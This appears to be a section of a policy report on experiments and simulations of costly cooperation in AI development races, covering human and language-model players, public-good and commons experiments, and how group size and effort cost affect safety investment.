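A law can bind every developer in the country, including those that would stay out of a private agreement, and it avoids the antitrust risk of such an agreement. But it cannot bind foreign companies. A foreign company that learns by copying the leaders' models would still slow down, because those models would arrive later, but one that makes its own discoveries would not. If the leaders were nine months ahead of such a company and a law delayed each generation of models by two months, their lead would last for about four generations. They would have to use that time to persuade the competitor to show some restraint, and Stafford and Trager's results suggest offering it technology in return before the gap becomes too small for it to accept.

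## Experiments on costly cooperation

The models of fisheries, research and races assume that each party works out its best choice and makes it. Experiments in which people play for money can test this assumption. Similar games with language models, and simulations in which simulated players copy whoever earns most, give less direct evidence.

### A race between two companies

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play competing companies. In each round, both players choose at the same time between Safe development, which moves a company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moves it 1.5 steps. The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round it ends with a probability of 20%, so the average length is nine. The company with the most steps wins 100 points, or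 50 if there is a tie. Players also earn points in every round:

| | Competitor plays Safe | Competitor plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

In these payoffs, the companies share a benefit of 4 in proportion to their speed, and each company that plays Safe pays an effort cost of 1.

At the end of the race, a company that has won or tied may suffer a setback and lose everything it earned in the race. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the company played Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a company that plays Unsafe in a third of its rounds under the 60% cap faces a 20% risk.

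Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and 340 finished. Each received £2 for taking part and a bonus of up to £5. The prize of 100 points was worth £2.

In a race of average length, two companies that always play Safe earn 59 points each. Two that always play Unsafe earn 68 each if they avoid a setback, so their expected payoff is 61.2 under the 10% cap, 27.2 under the 60% cap and 6.8 under the 90% cap. Companies therefore do much better when both play Safe than when both play Unsafe under the two higher caps, but not under the lowest. The temptation to cheat is large under all three. Against a competitor that always plays Safe, a company can win the whole prize by playing Unsafe in just one round of a nine-round race. Even under the 90% cap, this carries only a 10% risk of a setback and raises the company's expected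 payoff from 59 to 99.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time under the 10% cap, 55.8% under the 60% cap and 56.4% under the 90% cap. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, but the data did not support this. A player's choice in a separate gambling task also did not predict how often that player chose Unsafe.

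The higher rate under the 10% cap is weak evidence that people respond to risk. Fernández Domingos and Han added that treatment later, and 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% under the 60% cap and 43% under the 90% cap. Once they adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the caps were no longer statistically significant.

Players responded more clearly to each other. In one analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the competitor had just done so. Part of this may be because some pairs play Unsafe more often throughout. The analysis planned in advance accounts for such differences between pairs. Its estimated effect is less than half as large as in a comparable regression that does not account for them, and it narrowly misses statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

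The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both companies played Safe, the one further ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result is significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not in another (*p* = 0.113). After a round in which a player chose Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these analyses as exploratory and do not claim that they show cause and effect.

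The experiment varied only the risk cap and kept the effort cost of Safe play at 1, so it does not show how people respond to a higher cost. With the experiment's payoffs, two companies that always play Safe earn 68 − 9*c* each if Safe play costs *c* per round. This beats always playing Unsafe when *c* is below about 4.5 under the 60% cap, or below about 0.76 under the 10% cap. Researchers could repeat the race with costs of 0.5, 1 and 4 to test whether players switch to Unsafe as mutual safety loses its value.

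### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same rules to seven language models and compared 60 plays by each model with those of the 340 people. The table shows how often some of them chose Unsafe. The models' rates for each cap cover whole races, while the people's rates start from the second round.

| Player | First five rounds | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
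|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 100% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 100% | 80.1% | 69.9% |

Two larger models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, chose Unsafe in 22% and 33% of the first five rounds. Opus 5 did so almost every time under the 10% cap and almost never under the 90% cap. Its choices were close to the ones that earn the highest payoffs, and much closer than people's choices were. Fernández Domingos and Han had also simulated a population whose members copy successful strategies. In Pham and colleagues' reconstruction of this simulation, when imitation strongly favours the highest-earning strategies, members choose Unsafe 99% of the time under the 10% cap, 98% under the 60% cap and 2% under the 90% cap.

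GPT-5.4-nano came within two percentage points of the human average, but its pattern of play differed. When Pham and colleagues used the state of the race to predict each choice, the competitor's previous move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. People's play was also more varied. A clustering program sorted the sequences of play into eleven types, all of which occurred among the human players, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three.

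Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using two of the models.

| Companies in the race | Unsafe choices by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices by GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily more or less safe as competitors joined. The comparison would be hard to interpret in any case, because the benefit of 4 per round is shared among more companies while the cost of playing Safe stays at 1. If everyone plays Safe, each company earns 0.33 a round with three companies, earns nothing with four and loses 0.2 with five. The races therefore cannot separate the effect of more competitors from the effect of a lower payoff for safety.

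The models' choices depended heavily on wording. Pham and colleagues added a sentence about how willing the company's executive was to take risks, and Unsafe play rose by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, from the most cautious description to the boldest. They also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the main seven, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and an expected payoff only 17%. A model can therefore give a plausible answer in every round without keeping track of the race.

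### A lasting public good in the laboratory

Safety research is more like a stock that several parties build up than a race. Battaglini and colleagues tested their theory of such stocks in the laboratory with groups of three and five. In each period, participants divided an allowance between themselves, with each unit kept worth 1 to them, and a shared stock that never wore out. Every member also received a benefit each period proportional to the square root of the stock, so quadrupling the stock doubled the benefit. In half of the treatments, each participant could also withdraw up to an equal share of the stock.

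With these payoffs, the jointly optimal stock for three people is nine times as large as one person would build alone, and for five people it is 25 times as large. The theory described earlier predicts that, without threats, a group will build only as much as one person would, and less if members can withdraw.

Participants built the stock too slowly and left it too small in every treatment, and they built less when they could withdraw. But they contributed more than the theory predicted, especially at the start. Groups that could withdraw then ran the stock down until it was very close to the predicted level, which undid the effect of their high early contributions. Groups that could not withdraw kept adding smaller amounts and stayed well above the prediction.

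The comparison also tests whether people sustain cooperation through threats. In theory, a group can reach the joint optimum by punishing low contributors, but only if members can withdraw, because withdrawing is a harsh punishment. The groups that could withdraw did worse, which counts against this explanation. Battaglini and colleagues also ran a one-period version, in which nobody could later reward or punish anyone. For many sizes of the stock, average contributions were the same as in the full game.

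A pool of donated compute would probably last longer if developers could not reclaim what they had promised. The experiment does not show whether developers would promise less under that rule. Participants could not choose which rule applied to them, whereas a developer can refuse to join a pool it cannot leave.

This experiment did not vary the effort cost either. Giving up one unit of income always added one unit to the stock. If adding one unit took two units of income instead, the formulas predict that the stock would eventually be a quarter as large, with or without cooperation, and that the gain from cooperation would be half as large.

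### Talking about a shared resource

In the experiments so far, participants could not talk to each other. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, studied groups harvesting a common-pool resource, the kind of problem that the fishery model describes. They compared several arrangements:

- Participants could talk, either once or repeatedly.
- They could repeatedly impose sanctions on one another without talking.
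- They could talk once and then repeatedly impose sanctions.

In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom reports that participants in such experiments harvest too much when they are isolated and anonymous. Letting them talk reduces the overharvesting and raises their joint payoffs. In standard theory, talking should have no effect, because an unenforced promise does not change the payoffs, and a participant who would gain by harvesting more would still gain by breaking a promise not to.

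Mestelman and colleagues (2014), in *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource*, say the main thesis of this research is that non-binding talk may be enough for users to manage a commons efficiently without an outside regulator. They add that the results are not directly comparable with those of some later experiments, which measured total effort rather than the net return from the resource. The difference matters when effort is expensive, because a group can lose much of its profit to unnecessary effort while the resource looks healthy, as in the fishery with costly fishing days.

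### A simulation that varies the cost

The cost of cooperating is an explicit parameter in a simulation by LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*. They ask when AI researchers would follow voluntary ethical guidelines. Researchers work in groups of *N*, and each starts with an endowment of 1. A cooperator gives up a share *c* of it, for instance by taking extra precautions or turning down a lucrative project. If too few members of a group cooperate, then with probability *r* everyone in the group loses a share *m* of their endowment. The payoffs are

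| | Enough members cooperate | Too few cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 1 − *c* | 1 − *rm* − *c* |
| Defector | 1 | 1 − *rm* |

A defector is always better off by *c* than a cooperator in the same group. Cooperating pays only when it is decisive, which means that the group would otherwise fall exactly one short. On average, cooperators therefore do better than defectors only if

*rm* × (probability of being decisive) > *c*.

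Suppose a group needs half of its members to cooperate, and each of the others cooperates with probability one half.

| Group size | Chance of being decisive | Highest worthwhile cost if *rm* = 0.5 | Highest worthwhile cost if *rm* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 38% | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 25% | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.09 | 0.16 |

Cooperation does best in small groups when its cost is low and the perceived risk is high, though even a low cost does not guarantee success. LaCroix and Mohseni simulate a population of 100 in groups of up to 20, in which people tend to copy others who earn more. Depending on the parameters, the population settles on universal defection, a mixture of cooperators and defectors or, rarely, universal cooperation.

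They say the advantage of cooperating falls with every increase in group size, but their formula implies only that it tends to fall, because the number of cooperators required must be a whole number. For example, if 90% of the others cooperate, enlarging a group from two to three raises the chance of being decisive from 10% to 18%.

In this model, cooperation can collapse at effort costs well below the level where it stops benefiting the group. In a group of four that needs two cooperators, with *rm* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.3, two cooperators would incur a total cost of 0.6 and save the group an expected loss of 2, for a gain from cooperation of 1.4. But whatever share of the population cooperates, a member's chance of being decisive never exceeds 44%. Cooperating is therefore worth at most 0.22 to that member, less than its cost of 0.3, so nearly everyone ends up defecting.

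The members could solve this problem by talking. If one had credibly committed to cooperate and the other two had refused, the fourth would know that its choice was decisive and would give up 0.3 to avoid an expected loss of 0.5. The researchers in LaCroix and Mohseni's model cannot talk first because they meet at random, whereas frontier developers know who their competitors are.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, find a similar effect of group size among programs. They had three language models write strategies that served either the group or the individual player, then turn them into code. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever model and attitude earned more. In the larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total payoffs were low.

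In one of their games, each contribution of 1 doubles and is divided equally among all members. A contributor gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64, so the net cost of contributing rises from 0.5 to 0.97. Cooperation therefore costs each member more in a larger group, as it does in the races with more companies.

### From participants to companies

With five or six leading developers, the industry is closer to the small groups that favour cooperation in LaCroix and Mohseni's simulation than to the large ones. But cooperation spreads in their model through many people observing and copying one another, and a few companies that negotiate and plan ahead may behave quite differently.

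A player in the race experiment who suffered a setback also had less at stake than a developer would: the player lost a few pounds, kept the £2 for taking part, and harmed no one else, whereas a developer could lose its business, and an accident could hurt its competitors and the public. The experiment therefore leaves out harm to others, the main reason to expect developers to do too little safety work.

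Antitrust law also leaves companies less free to talk than Ostrom's participants were. The finding that talking helps therefore applies more easily to developers dividing up hours on a shared safety cluster than to developers agreeing on the pace of development.

Students and online participants make these choices alone and within minutes. A company decides over months, with advice from lawyers and pressure from investors, and may calculate its payoffs more carefully than the players in the race did. This would not necessarily make the company safer, since playing Unsafe for a single round against a trusting competitor was very profitable. Researchers could test this by running the race with teams of managers from technology companies and larger prizes.

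Language models are a poor substitute for either group. They are cheap to run through thousands of races, so they are useful for finding faults in an experiment's design before people take part. But one sentence about an executive's attitude can change how often they play Unsafe by more than 50 percentage points, so the results depend as much on the researcher's wording as on the incentives in the game.
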